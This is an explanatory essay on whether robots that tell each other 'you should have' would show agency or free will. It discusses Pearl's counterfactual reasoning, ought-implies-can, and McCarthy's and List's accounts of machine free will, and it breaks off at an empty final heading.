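# Whether machines that say "you should have" show agency or free will

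## What "you should have" says, and the kinds of agency at issue

People often correct or blame one another by comparing what someone did with what that person might have done instead, as in "You should have passed me the ball." Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for his work on probabilistic reasoning in machines, said in a 2018 interview that the first evidence of free will in robots would be that they begin to talk to each other like this (*To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Quanta Magazine). His remark raises the question of what such talk shows about the machine that produces it, which philosophers, linguists and computer scientists all have some claim to answer.

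"You should have passed" relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. It also expresses a judgement of the person who did not pass. A speaker can be right about the counterfactual but wrong about the judgement, and the same words can express different judgements.

### Three uses of "should have"

An engineer who says that a collapsed bridge should have held may mean only that collapse was unlikely, given the load and the steel. Cariani (2013), in *Epistemic and Deontic Should*, gives "There should be beer in the fridge" as an example of this use. The sentence is acceptable roughly when the evidence makes beer in the fridge probable. But unlike "probably", this "should" can still apply when the expected thing is known not to have happened. One can suppose that Bill is sick although he should not be, whereas it makes no sense to suppose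 that Bill is sick although he probably isn't. In the same way, the engineer can say that the bridge should have held while knowing that it collapsed.

The engineer may also mean that the bridge failed at what bridges are for. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, uses a pen to distinguish expectation from function. A dropped pen ought to fall, in the sense that we expect it to, but nobody would call it a bad pen if it hovered. A pen that releases no ink is a bad pen because it fails at its function. In this functional sense, a car with a flat battery ought to start even when its owner expects that it won't. The designer is not always at fault for such failures, since even well-made cars wear out. Whether the engineer means expectation or function, the remark is about the bridge, not addressed to it.

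Advice addresses someone, as in Cariani's example "You should bet on Barcelona". Whether that advice is right depends on how well the bet serves a goal (winning money), not on how likely the person is to place it. Cariani imagines a superstitious fan who always bets on Barcelona unless he sees a rare cloud pattern. The fan will almost certainly bet on Barcelona, but he shouldn't if the team is slightly more likely to lose than to win.

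Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, adds that advice has to name something the person can do. His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health. Larry ought to win the lottery in the sense that it would be just, but no friend would advise him to win it, because winning is not in his power. Nor is he accountable for failing to win. Advice in the past tense comes too late to change what the person did, but it can help them next time. A coach going through a recording can say "you should have passed there" to help a player in later games, without any reproach. Computer scientists would call the coach's task credit assignment, which means working out which action or component produced a result, so that it can be changed.

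Blame holds someone responsible for a wrong or a failure, which goes further than finding that they caused it. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) distinguishes blame from advice using a case from the philosopher Peter Vranas. A student has gone to the movies instead of writing a paper due at nine, and at 8:57 asks the professor what to do. "You should turn in your paper by nine" is useless as advice, because the student can't write the paper in three minutes, but it is appropriate as blame. If the student had spent the past month in a coma, blame would be out of place, though the professor could still use those words to express an ideal.

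"You should have" can express blame, advice or only surprise, so a transcript of robots saying it to each other would not settle which they were expressing. One would have to look at the remark's effects, such as whether it changed the next play or how the robots treated the one that had failed.

### From "should have" to "could have"

Pearl takes "should have" to mean that the other robot could have controlled the urges behind its action. He relies on an old principle, "ought implies can". In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) state it as the claim that whenever an agent ought to do an act, the agent can do it. They count Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among those who accept it.

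Bradley sets out two reasons for believing the principle that "ought" implies "can". One concerns deliberation, since a sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast cannot sensibly wonder whether to land there. The other concerns excuses, since a swimmer has no duty to rescue a drowning man if sharks would stop her from reaching him. When either reason is applied to the past, "should have" seems to imply "could have".

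The "can" that advice presupposes is demanding, since it requires everything needed for the act to be in place at that moment. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes a man named Jones who is lost in the woods with a dead phone. Jones knows how to navigate by phone, much as a pianist can play the piano even when no piano is around, but it would be absurd to insist that he should consult the phone's map.

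Ordinary speakers do not always follow the principle, however. In one experiment by Henne and colleagues, a man named Adams has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, thirty minutes' drive away. When his car broke down on the way, 68% of participants denied that at 11:45 he still ought to meet his friend at noon. When he had stayed at home until 11:45 because he no longer wanted to go, 60% said that he still ought to, although they knew he could not get there in time. In a follow-up experiment, participants' judgments of what an agent ought to do correlated with how much they blamed the agent, but not significantly with what they thought the agent could do. Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought" does not imply "can" by virtue of its meaning.

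Bradley argues that whether "ought" implies "can" depends on how "ought" is used. When it is used to give advice, it implies "can". When it is used to blame, it also implies "can", unless the agent is to blame for the inability, as the student at the movies was. When it is used to state an ideal, it does not imply "can", so a kleptomaniac ought not to steal even if she can't help it. Bradley also considers a weaker principle from Andrew Bassford, "ought implies can or could have", which accounts for the student but not the kleptomaniac.

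Only the weaker principle matters for a reproach about the past, and the lunch experiment does not refute it. Adams could not reach the restaurant from his house at 11:45, but he could have left at 11:30. A study by Buckwalter and Turri, which Henne and colleagues also describe, is harder to reconcile with the principle. In it, 80% of participants chose the statement that a man was obligated to collect a friend from the airport and physically unable to do so. But people may think that a promise still binds a man whom they would never blame for breaking it. The link between "you should have", meant as blame, and some earlier "you could have" therefore looks fairly secure.

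### Computing what would have happened

Pearl's technical work concerns the counterfactual part of the sentence. He computes counterfactuals from a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for which variables determine which others. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he illustrated the difference between seeing and doing with a barometer. A falling barometer predicts rain, but forcing the needle down does not. Counterfactuals also require revising the model in light of what has already happened. Pearl called the procedure a simple three-step process of inferring the hidden facts, changing the action, and recomputing the result.

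A soccer player can shoot or pass. The goalkeeper is equally likely to rush out or stay back, and the player's choice doesn't affect which happens. A shot scores only if the goalkeeper stays back, and a pass scores only if the goalkeeper rushes out.

| | Keeper rushes out | Keeper stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Player shoots | no goal | goal |
| Player passes | goal | no goal |

Before the play, a pass and a shot each have a 0.5 probability of scoring. The player shoots and misses. What would have happened if the player had passed?

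1. *Infer the hidden facts.* A shot always fails against a rushing keeper and never fails against one who stays. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the keeper rushed, given the failed shot, is (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.
2. *Change the action.* Replace the shot with a pass, and leave the keeper out of the goal, where the first step put him.
3. *Recompute.* With the keeper out, a pass scores. The probability that a pass would have scored is 1.

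The rise from 0.5 to 1 comes entirely from the first step, because the failed shot reveals where the keeper was. Without that step, the answer stays at 0.5, which is what passing achieves in general rather than what it would have achieved on this occasion.

The second step changes the action but none of its causes. Schwarz finds that people reason the same way about everyday choices. Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000, and he would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. Nobody tells him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich, because people weighing an act consider what would result from it, not what might have led to it.

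So the counterfactual behind "you should have passed" is true, but the player is not to blame, because neither option was better given what the player knew. If the player had passed and failed, the same three steps would have shown with equal certainty that a shot would have scored. A teammate that reproached the player whenever such a counterfactual was true would complain after every failure, whichever option the player had chosen. The complaint would also be useless as advice, since a pass on the next play would again score half the time.

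Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which the option that would have turned out best is not the right choice. A physician has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A relieves the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one cures the condition and the other kills the patient, and she cannot find out which is which. In fact B is the cure. Given what she knows, she ought to give A. The counterfactual that B would have cured the patient is true, but she should not be reproached for refusing to gamble with his life.

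Blame therefore depends on what the agent knew at the time. Suppose the soccer player had seen the keeper start forward, so that the chance of a rush was 0.9. A pass would then have scored nine times in ten and a shot once in ten, so "you should have passed" would have some basis. Yet the counterfactual computed after the failed shot still has probability 1.

### Goal-directed agency, free will and moral responsibility

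Pearl's proposal is about free will, but a machine's "you should have" might be evidence of something less, or people might take it for something more. The least demanding kind of agency is goal-directed agency, which is acting on representations of the world in pursuit of goals. Schwarz sketches a robot with this kind of agency, in which a database stores goals and information and a processor chooses motor commands by their likely effects. For instance, one command normally raises the left arm, but presses it against the wall if a wall is in the way. Such a robot can choose well or badly by its own goals without ever considering what it could have done earlier.

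Free will is the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of what makes an action "up to" someone: that she could have chosen otherwise, and that she is the source of the action. Many philosophers require both.

A person is morally responsible for an action if she is a fit target of praise or blame for it. In the sense that matters most for the free will debate, a person who deserves blame deserves it simply because she did wrong, whatever good or harm the blame does. Blaming her seems unfair unless the action was up to her, so most philosophers think moral responsibility requires free will. Some define free will as whatever control moral responsibility requires.

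Having options to choose from may not amount to that control. Wright (2022) observes in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that decision theory successfully models people as choosing among options in light of their goals, but is not meant to model the practice of blaming them. Choice in this sense may therefore not be enough to make anyone responsible. A soccer robot could make such choices, and it would still be an open question whether it deserved a teammate's blame.

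All of this involves a dispute about determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world in the distant past make everything that happens inevitable. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

The two camps disagree mainly about "could have". Classical compatibilists took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to, which may well be true in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample it regards as decisive. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she was unable to because she could not want to.

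Many incompatibilists prefer a stricter reading, on which she could have done otherwise only if that was possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed. If determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise in this sense. Critics such as David Lewis reply that free will does not require this much. The choice of reading also affects "ought implies can". *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* points out that an argument that determinism rules out obligation must use the same "can" throughout. A weak, conditional "can" makes the principle easier to accept, but determinism does not obviously take away the ability to do otherwise in that sense.

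The goalkeeper calculation does not show which of these readings is correct. It assumes a pass in place of the shot, so it cannot show that this player, with the same habits and the same view of the keeper, was able to pass. A classical compatibilist would ask whether the player would have passed if they had wanted to. An incompatibilist would also require that the past had left both the shot and the pass open.

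## Pearl's claim that robots blaming each other would be the first sign of free will

In the 2018 interview, Quanta Magazine asked Pearl whether it would be obvious when robots had free will. He expected the first evidence to come when they "start communicating with each other counterfactually", and gave "You should have done better" as an example. If a team of soccer robots began to talk like this, he said, "then we'll know that they have a sensation of free will". He imagined one robot complaining to another that it had been waiting for a pass that never came. He expected the next sign to be "better soccer".

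This report refers to the proposal as Pearl's sign. Pearl was already thinking along these lines in a 2012 interview for Cambridge University Press, *Judea Pearl on the future of causality and computer intelligence*. He predicted that free will would become a lively topic as robots grew more autonomous and better at counterfactual and introspective reasoning, which he thought they would need in order to learn from regret. His full argument, which is mostly about what "you should have" is good for, is in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie but in his own first person.

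### The house robot and the coach

A household robot turns on the vacuum cleaner while its owner is asleep, and the owner tells it, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The owner wants the robot to understand that the vacuuming was at fault, but doesn't want it to stop vacuuming upstairs for good. The robot should work out without being told that vacuuming downstairs while the owner sleeps would be just as bad, and that it may vacuum when the owner is awake or out, or when the vacuum cleaner has a silencer.

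The robot can work it out if it knows that vacuum cleaners make noise, that noise wakes people up, and that waking up makes some of them unhappy. Moving the vacuum cleaner downstairs leaves this causal chain intact, so the complaint still applies. A silencer breaks the first link, and an empty house breaks the second. A robot that had learned only that complaints go with vacuuming upstairs early in the morning could not tell whether the vacuuming, the place or the time mattered. It might never clean the bedroom again, or it might vacuum the hallway at the same hour the next day.

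To learn from the owner's complaint, the robot needs a model of the house, but it doesn't need to know anything about itself. Pearl's other example asks more of the listener. A coach pulls a player out of a soccer game and says, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." Pearl and Mackenzie explain the remark roughly as follows:

1. The coach wants the player to choose differently in similar situations from now on.
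2. The coach can't list those situations, because there are far too many of them and he hardly knows them himself.
3. He can't name the faulty part of the player's mind either. Pearl and Mackenzie picture the decision as the work of competing "software packages", which in a person are nameless neural paths that no outsider can refer to.
4. Both of them know what the player did, however, and the action represents what he intended at the time. So the coach points to the action.
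5. The player finds the packages that led to it and changes their priorities, so that next time passing to Charlie comes out on top.

In *Judea Pearl*, a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast, Pearl described the alternative. The coach would have to tell the player to change his software, but the coach doesn't know that software. The player knows it and can "tweak the right module" himself.

Pearl and Mackenzie conjecture that a team of robots, however skilled individually, would play better soccer if engineers programmed them to communicate as if they had free will and could choose among options.

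The argument gives a good reason for pointing to an action instead of a mechanism, but it assumes that the speaker can't access the mechanism. Robots that run identical software could send each other corrected settings, so saying "you should have passed" would save them nothing. The assumption is safer for neural networks, since Pearl and Mackenzie note that a programmer whose network fails has no idea how to fix it.

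The argument also assumes that the player can identify what in himself caused the mistake. Pearl and Mackenzie weaken this assumption when they write that a player may give reasons for passing to Joe instead of Charlie, but that those reasons rarely triggered the pass consciously and he may have constructed them afterwards. A player who can't tell what produced his action could still improve by weakening whatever was active in him just before it. This kind of credit assignment requires a record of recent activity but no understanding of it. So the coach's remark might help even a player who has no model of himself.

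The coach does not have to blame anyone either. Pearl and Mackenzie describe his remark as a quick way to pass on useful information, which makes it advice. In the AI Podcast interview, Pearl went further and imagined robots that slap each other on the wrist and bench a teammate for failing to pass. Those robots would be holding one another responsible, but the coach argument gives no reason to think this would work better than advice.

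### "What if I change my mind?"

The coach speaks after the play. Pearl and Mackenzie also want machines to ask a related question before they act, namely what would happen if they did something other than what they intend. They write the answer as a probability:

P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = y′ | X = x)

X is the action, x is what the machine is about to do, and x′ is an alternative. Y<sub>x′</sub> is the outcome that would follow if the machine took the alternative. The formula gives the probability of outcome y′ under x′, given that the machine intended x. "I should have acted differently" requires a longer condition, X = x and Y = y, because by then the machine also knows how its action turned out. Statisticians call the shorter formula the "effect of treatment on the treated" and use it, for instance, to work out how patients who took a drug would have fared without it.

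The intention matters because whatever caused it may also affect the outcome. Suppose that a team's robots intend to shoot in half of their attacks and to pass in the other half. When they do what they intend, shots score 30% of the time and passes 20%. In training, the coach sometimes orders a pass at random, whatever the robot intended, and these ordered passes score 40% of the time. Half of them come from robots that intended to pass anyway, and those score 20% of the time. Let q be the scoring rate for the other half, from robots that intended to shoot. Then

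0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × q = 0.4

and q is 0.6. A robot that notices it is about to shoot should pass instead, which doubles its chance of a goal from 30% to 60%.

This could happen if the robots tend to be inclined to shoot when defenders are crowding the ball, which is also when a teammate is likely to be free. The robot's intention to shoot would then give it information about the field that it had not otherwise registered. In the earlier goalkeeper example, the intention provided no such information because the player's choice was unrelated to where the keeper went.

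The robot would make a mistake if it compared the 30% for intended shots with the 20% for intended passes and decided to shoot. In his lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl warns against this mistake in a short verse, writing that whatever an act reveals about the motives behind such acts should never help anyone decide whether to choose it. The formula is consistent with this rule even though it treats an intention as evidence, because it holds the intention fixed while comparing the two actions. Switching to a pass does not put a robot in the situations in which robots usually intend to pass. However, if the robots made a habit of overruling their intentions, they might begin to form different ones, and the coach would have to collect the figures again.

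Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of a former smoker who feels tempted to light a cigarette. They say he should think hard about what lies behind the temptation and ask whether doing the opposite might turn out better. They regard the ability to notice one's own intention and use it as evidence as a level of self-awareness that no machine known to Pearl had reached in 2018. They connect this ability to free will because a machine that forms an intention, becomes aware of it and then does something else seems to have free will. The arithmetic is easy once the figures are available, but the machine must also be able to read its own intention before acting on it, which is harder.

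### The software Pearl thinks a machine would need

Pearl and Mackenzie say that software giving a machine "the benefits of agency" would have at least three parts:

- a causal model of the world, like the one that the house robot uses to interpret the complaint;
- a causal model of its own software, however superficial;
- a memory that records how its intentions correspond to events in the outside world.

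A machine's model of its own software is a self-model, meaning a system's representation of its own workings, dispositions or options. It has to be a summary, because no machine can process a complete copy of its own software. Pearl's *Turing Award Lecture* (2021), the transcript of a 2012 talk, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who expected programmers to find the cause of a program's weakness and correct it. Pearl asked why a machine with a blueprint of itself shouldn't do the same, by finding the weakness and changing the priorities of its competing parts.

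The memory lets the machine answer when someone asks why it did something. Sometimes it could reply that the alternative was less attractive, but at other times it could only say "I wish I knew why."

Pearl and Mackenzie suggest that children may learn about causes in a similar way. A child knows what she is about to do, does something else for fun, and keeps track of how good her first intention would have been. When people begin to adjust their own software in light of such records, they write, people begin to take moral responsibility for their actions. Adjustment alone can't be sufficient, because a spam filter also adjusts when a user corrects it, and nobody holds it responsible for the mail it lost. If a machine with all three parts is responsible for its actions, much of the reason must be its self-model.

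### McCarthy on having options and knowing about them

In *Free Will, Even for Robots* (2000), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already proposed a kind of free will for robots that involves no blame. He distinguishes having choices from knowing that one has them. An agent's choices are all the results it can achieve in its situation, which McCarthy writes as Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}, where P is the agent and s the situation. He traces the human sense of free will to knowledge of this set.

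McCarthy tests what a machine "can" do by replacing its outputs with other signals and seeing what some sequence of those signals would bring about. In his smallest example, three simple automata are wired together and everything they do is determined. The first sends the signal 2, which moves the second from state 0 to state 2. The second can never return to a lower state, so it will never be in state 1. If the first had sent the signal 1 instead, the second would have gone to state 1. McCarthy concludes that the first automaton can put the second in state 1, but won't.

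This works like replacing the shot with a pass in Pearl's computation, and it also doesn't require the past to have left both options open. McCarthy also shows that what a person can do depends on where we make the cut. Some sequence of joint movements would carry a person over a building, so if we cut at the joints, people can jump over buildings. If we cut at the nerve signals going to the muscles, they can't, but anyone can ride a unicycle. If we cut at the point where a decision leaves the will, a person who doesn't know the president's private number can't dial it. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" is useful. A robot that blames a teammate would need one of the narrower senses, because otherwise it could blame him for omitting any movement that his joints allow.

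A typical chess program lists its legal moves, scores each one and plays the best. McCarthy says it has a little free will because it considers alternatives, while a car has none. But the program never considers its options as a set, as a human player does when she sees that her position is cramped. McCarthy thinks useful robots will need to do this. His examples of thoughts they should be able to represent include "Yesterday I could have made my reservation and got a cheap fare." A robot could learn from that thought without another robot blaming it, and McCarthy explicitly leaves credit and blame aside.

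In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) also explains where a deterministic machine's "sensation of free will" would come from. The machine generates its options using a theory that doesn't determine which one it will take, and it can inspect the stage at which it has identified them. A deterministic mechanism then makes the choice.

Pearl's slides list four questions that a computational account of free will should answer: what mental activity produces the illusion of acting freely, how it does so, whether the resulting distortion is harmless or dispensable, and what the illusion is useful for. McCarthy's explanation addresses the first two, while the coach argument addresses only the last. A machine could therefore have the sensation McCarthy describes without ever saying "you should have."

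### Sensation, illusion and free will

When Quanta Magazine asked Pearl about free will, he said flatly that there would be robots with it. But he said their talk would reveal a *sensation* of free will, and a person can have a sensation of something that isn't there. Pearl often calls free will an illusion. He also calls himself a compatibilist, which is awkward because compatibilists usually hold that free will is real.

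Pearl and Mackenzie try to reconcile the two by distinguishing levels of description. Processes look deterministic at the level of neurons, while at the level of thought we have a vivid sense of options. They compare this to physics, whose equations work equally well backwards at the microscopic scale, although smoke never flows back into a chimney. The comparison fits compatibilism better than the view that free will is an illusion, because the smoke's one-way movement is real even though the equations for its molecules are reversible.

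In the 2019 AI Podcast interview, Pearl said that a test of free will "doesn't exist yet". So far, he could offer only robots that reproach each other and play better soccer because of it. He also described a machine that looks at a blueprint of itself and sees that it would perform differently if it changed something, and said, "That is what we mean by free will." He predicted machines that act as though they and other machines have free will. He said that "faking it is having it" and that no one would be able to tell these machines from ones that really had free will.

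By 2024 Pearl was saying what sounds like the opposite. In the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he again expected computer systems to act as though they had free will, but said they would not have it. He thought the systems would be trustworthy because they would understand people who talked about their own free will.

These statements are consistent if Pearl uses "free will" in two senses. The first is a power to escape causation, which neither people nor machines have. The second is the ability to represent one's options and intentions and to change what one does as a result, which a machine could have as fully as a person. In that case, robots blaming each other could only be evidence of free will in the second sense.

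"Faking it is having it" comes from Pearl's view of intelligence. In his Turing lecture, he answered the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that someone could answer questions in Chinese from a rule book without understanding Chinese. Pearl replied that no such book could exist. He estimated that even for a toy story with ten yes-or-no variables, the book would need about 1,000 entries for probabilities, 1,000 times as many to cover actions, and 1,000 times as many again for counterfactuals, or about a billion in all. A machine that answers well must therefore be using the structure of the problem, which is what Pearl means by understanding.

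This is a reasonable argument about counterfactual reasoning, but "you should have passed" is easy to fake. One line of code could make a robot say it after every missed shot. It is much harder to say it only when a pass was the better choice, and to improve the team by doing so. Better soccer is a later sign of the same thing, and it also helps to rule out robots that merely repeat the phrase.

How the robots came to talk this way also matters. When Marshall asked about attitudes to free will and responsibility, Pearl said he couldn't speculate whether they would emerge on their own in machines that reason counterfactually, and that engineers might have to program them in. If engineers program robots to say "you should have", the remark is evidence only that the program works. It would be more surprising from robots trained only to win at soccer, because something about their situation must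 have made it worth saying. Pearl's 2024 prediction was closer to this second case. He thought that if intelligent machines faced many environments, those with the illusion of free will would outlast the others, and that engineers could then learn what advantage the illusion gave them.

Pearl's sign could be evidence for three different conclusions. The weakest, which the coach argument supports, is that "you should have" is a useful thing for robots to say. A stronger conclusion is that the robots have self-models. Pearl's software would give them one, but useful talk alone does not prove that they have it, since a record of recent activity might be enough to produce such talk. The strongest conclusion is that they have free will. This follows from a self-model only if free will consists in being able to represent and revise one's own choices, as Pearl's remark about the blueprint implies.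 Many compatibilists would also require something more, such as sensitivity to moral reasons. An incompatibilist would reject the inference for any deterministic machine.

### Whose free will would the remark reveal?

As Pearl explained the phrase to Quanta Magazine, a robot that tells another "you should have" is crediting the listener with control over its own urges, not claiming such control for itself. A chess program might tell its human opponent that she should have castled, and be right that she could have, but this wouldn't show that the program was free to do anything. The remark doesn't guarantee that the listener has control either, since people say such things to cars that won't start.

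If all the robots on a team run the same software, anything one robot correctly says about a teammate's control also applies to the speaker. But an observer would need evidence other than the remark itself to establish that it is correct.

Pearl's account of compassion suggests a connection between blaming others and having a model of oneself. In the AI Podcast interview, he said that the easiest way for him to model another person is to map that person onto the model he already has of himself. Pearl and Mackenzie similarly expect that once engineers have programmed self-awareness, empathy and fairness will follow, because these use the same computations with another agent added. A robot that worked this way would have to represent its own options before it could represent a teammate's, so its complaints would be evidence that it had a self-model. However, engineers could give a robot a detailed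 model of its teammates and none of itself, and it might make the same complaints.

The listener's behaviour may be more informative. Suppose a robot hears "you should have passed" and then begins to pass whenever defenders crowd it, even in parts of the field where nobody has corrected it, but still shoots when it has a clear path to goal. It has then met the standard Pearl set for the house robot, because it has generalised neither too far nor too little. An experimenter could also send a matching robot only a signal that the play had failed, to see whether the words added anything. If the robot that heard the words learned faster or generalised better, it must have used the information in them about passing. The experimenter could then disable that robot's model of itself and repeat the test to find out whether it had used the model too.

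## The view that a system has free will if choice best explains what it does

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List holds that a system has free will if we have good reasons to explain its behaviour as that of an agent who chooses between alternatives and controls the resulting actions. He looks at how an observer has to explain what a robot does, whereas Pearl looked for free will in what robots say to each other.

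List starts from the way judges use the idea. A judge who has to decide whether a woman signed a contract freely doesn't ask whether she could have broken the laws of nature, or whether she controlled everything that shaped her character. Nobody could pass such a test. The judge wants to know whether she was a competent adult or was acting out of compulsion or while drunk. In a criminal case, the judge wants to tell a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker. List proposes three conditions that support these distinctions:

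- *Intentional agency.* The system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Some compatibilists, including Harry Frankfurt, think free will doesn't require alternatives. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's argument, sometimes agreed. His example was Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly said "I can do no other." List replies that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

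### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system by its beliefs and goals. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, List pointed out that they had agreed weeks earlier to talk that day. Anyone who knew about the agreement could have predicted that both would turn up, but nobody could have predicted it by tracking the molecules in their bodies.

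For Dennett, anything that people can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an agent. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the explanation as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. The licence is not the ability itself, and a person can have either without the other.

In the 2024 abstract of his paper, List asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent, but in the 2025 versions he asks only for good explanatory reasons to do so. The difference matters for machines because goals may be the most convenient way to explain what a program does, even when an engineer could explain it without them.

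A human body consists of mindless cells, so consisting of mindless parts doesn't count against a computer. A more serious worry is that language models may have no beliefs, since they can answer the same question differently when users reword it. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world would help it predict. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode positions in space and time. In the interview with Carroll, he treated language models as an open case.

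List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and goals already assumes that there were alternatives. Political scientists who explain why a woman voted for a party assume that she could have voted for another, and that she chose by comparing the parties in light of her preferences. Similarly, an investigator may ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

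Advice rests on the same assumption. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, also from 2024, List argues that a theory of rational choice can't guide anyone who has only one option. It would either recommend that option, which is trivial, or recommend something impossible, which violates the principle that "ought implies can".

### Control over an action

List defines control by two counterfactuals. A mental state is what made the difference to an action if both of these are true:

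1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

His example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He would have kept his arm down without that intention, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had been sitting in another chair. A soccer robot would fail the first test if a faulty leg sent the ball to a teammate whatever the robot intended. It would fail the second if the leg only occasionally carried out the robot's intention to pass.

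In reply to the objection that the robot's circuits alone explain what it does, List argues that their exact state is usually too specific to be what made the difference. Suppose that thousands of slightly different electrical states would all have amounted to an intention to pass. The robot would still have passed if it had been in another of them, so its exact state did not make the difference. The intention may have, if the robot would not have passed without it.

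### Open options in a deterministic program

A deterministic program seems to leave no alternatives, because its complete state at one moment fixes what it does next. List answers that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose that a soccer robot's code can be in four complete states:

| State of the code | What the robot believes and wants | Next action |
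|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defenders are close; it wants a goal | Pass |
| 2 | Defenders are close; it wants a goal | Shoot |
| 3 | The path is clear; it wants a goal | Shoot |
| 4 | The path is clear; it wants a goal | Shoot |

An engineer who knows the state of the code can always predict the action. But if we describe the robot only by its beliefs and goals, either action can follow when defenders are close, because that description covers both state 1 and state 2. List holds that free will requires alternatives at this higher level, which he calls the level of agency.

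When the path is clear, the robot always shoots, even on the higher-level description. List doesn't conclude that such a robot has no choice. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he insists that he could order something else. He relies on the distinction in decision theory between what is possible and what is rational. The explanation of the robot's shot treats passing as an option and then gives the reason for rejecting it. So the argument from levels shows only that deterministic code doesn't rule out alternatives. To show that the robot has them, List needs the further claim that the best explanation of its behaviour mentions options.

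Carroll compared the argument to a coin toss, which is open only in the sense that nobody knows how the coin will land. List, who wanted the openness of choices to be more than ignorance, replied that solid surfaces, universities and unemployment don't appear in particle physics either, yet are real. He thinks that if the best science of a higher level describes more than one possible outcome, we should accept that description too. He and Marcus Pivato have imagined a system with infinitely many levels that is deterministic at the odd-numbered levels and indeterministic at the even-numbered ones, so whether it counts as deterministic depends on the level chosen.

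The comparison with solid surfaces doesn't settle the matter. A table is still solid after a physicist has described its atoms, but once an engineer adds that the robot was in state 1, a shot no longer seems to have been possible. List would say the engineer is now addressing a different question, at another level of description, while an incompatibilist would take the engineer to have discovered that the robot had no choice.

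### Thermostats and chess computers

List does not attribute free will to a thermostat. We can describe it as believing that a room is too cold and choosing to turn on the heating, but a mechanical explanation works just as well and is simpler.

He says the same of a chess computer, although McCarthy credited such programs with a little free will because they compare their legal moves. Decision theory likewise describes choosing as comparing options. But List points out that the computer also follows a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board, and we can state that rule without mentioning options or goals.

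List's treatment of the chess computer is less secure than his treatment of the thermostat. Chess has far too many positions to write out the rule position by position. In practice, the rule is to make the move that scores highest, which again involves comparing moves. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote. He also allows that an AI system has the same claim to free will as a human being if the system is so complex that explaining it without agency is practically infeasible.

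Which explanations are feasible depends on who is explaining. A listener commenting on the Carroll interview wrote that his dog barks at a door the wind has blown open, because the dog thinks the door moved by itself. Conversely, better tools might let engineers explain today's language models without mentioning goals, and it would be odd if inventing those tools took away the models' free will. List can answer that explanations are only evidence, and that evidence can change while the facts stay the same. But then he needs to say what the facts are. His two counterfactuals about control are the best candidates, because they are true or false regardless of who is explaining the system.

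Engineers can test those counterfactuals by looking inside a system and changing its states, which someone who only observes its behaviour can't do. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering both its architecture and its behaviour. Other researchers have proposed formal ways to compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a mere device.

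### Free will without consciousness or responsibility

List's conditions don't include experience. Scientists can check from the outside whether a system has goals, options and control, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like for the system itself. List thinks a being without experiences could in principle meet all three conditions, and a being with experiences might make no choices. He also thinks corporations probably have free will, since economists explain their behaviour as choices among options, although he doesn't think they are conscious.

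List also distinguishes free will from the experience of having it, and thinks either could occur without the other. So for him, even proof that robots had Pearl's "sensation of free will" would leave open whether they had free will.

Free will is also not enough for moral responsibility. List thinks that chimpanzees probably have free will, but nobody holds them morally responsible for what they do. A responsible agent must also be able to think in moral terms, and List added in the interview that the agent must have had the relevant information.

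Carroll also raised the difficulty that a user can change a language model's personality with a single instruction. List agreed that this matters for responsibility, because people who blame someone for a past act assume that the same agent is still there. If a model's goals and attitudes change completely from one prompt to the next, it may be better to think of it as a series of short-lived agents, in which case a user who says "you should have done better" would be blaming an agent that had done nothing wrong.

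### What List's view implies about "you should have"

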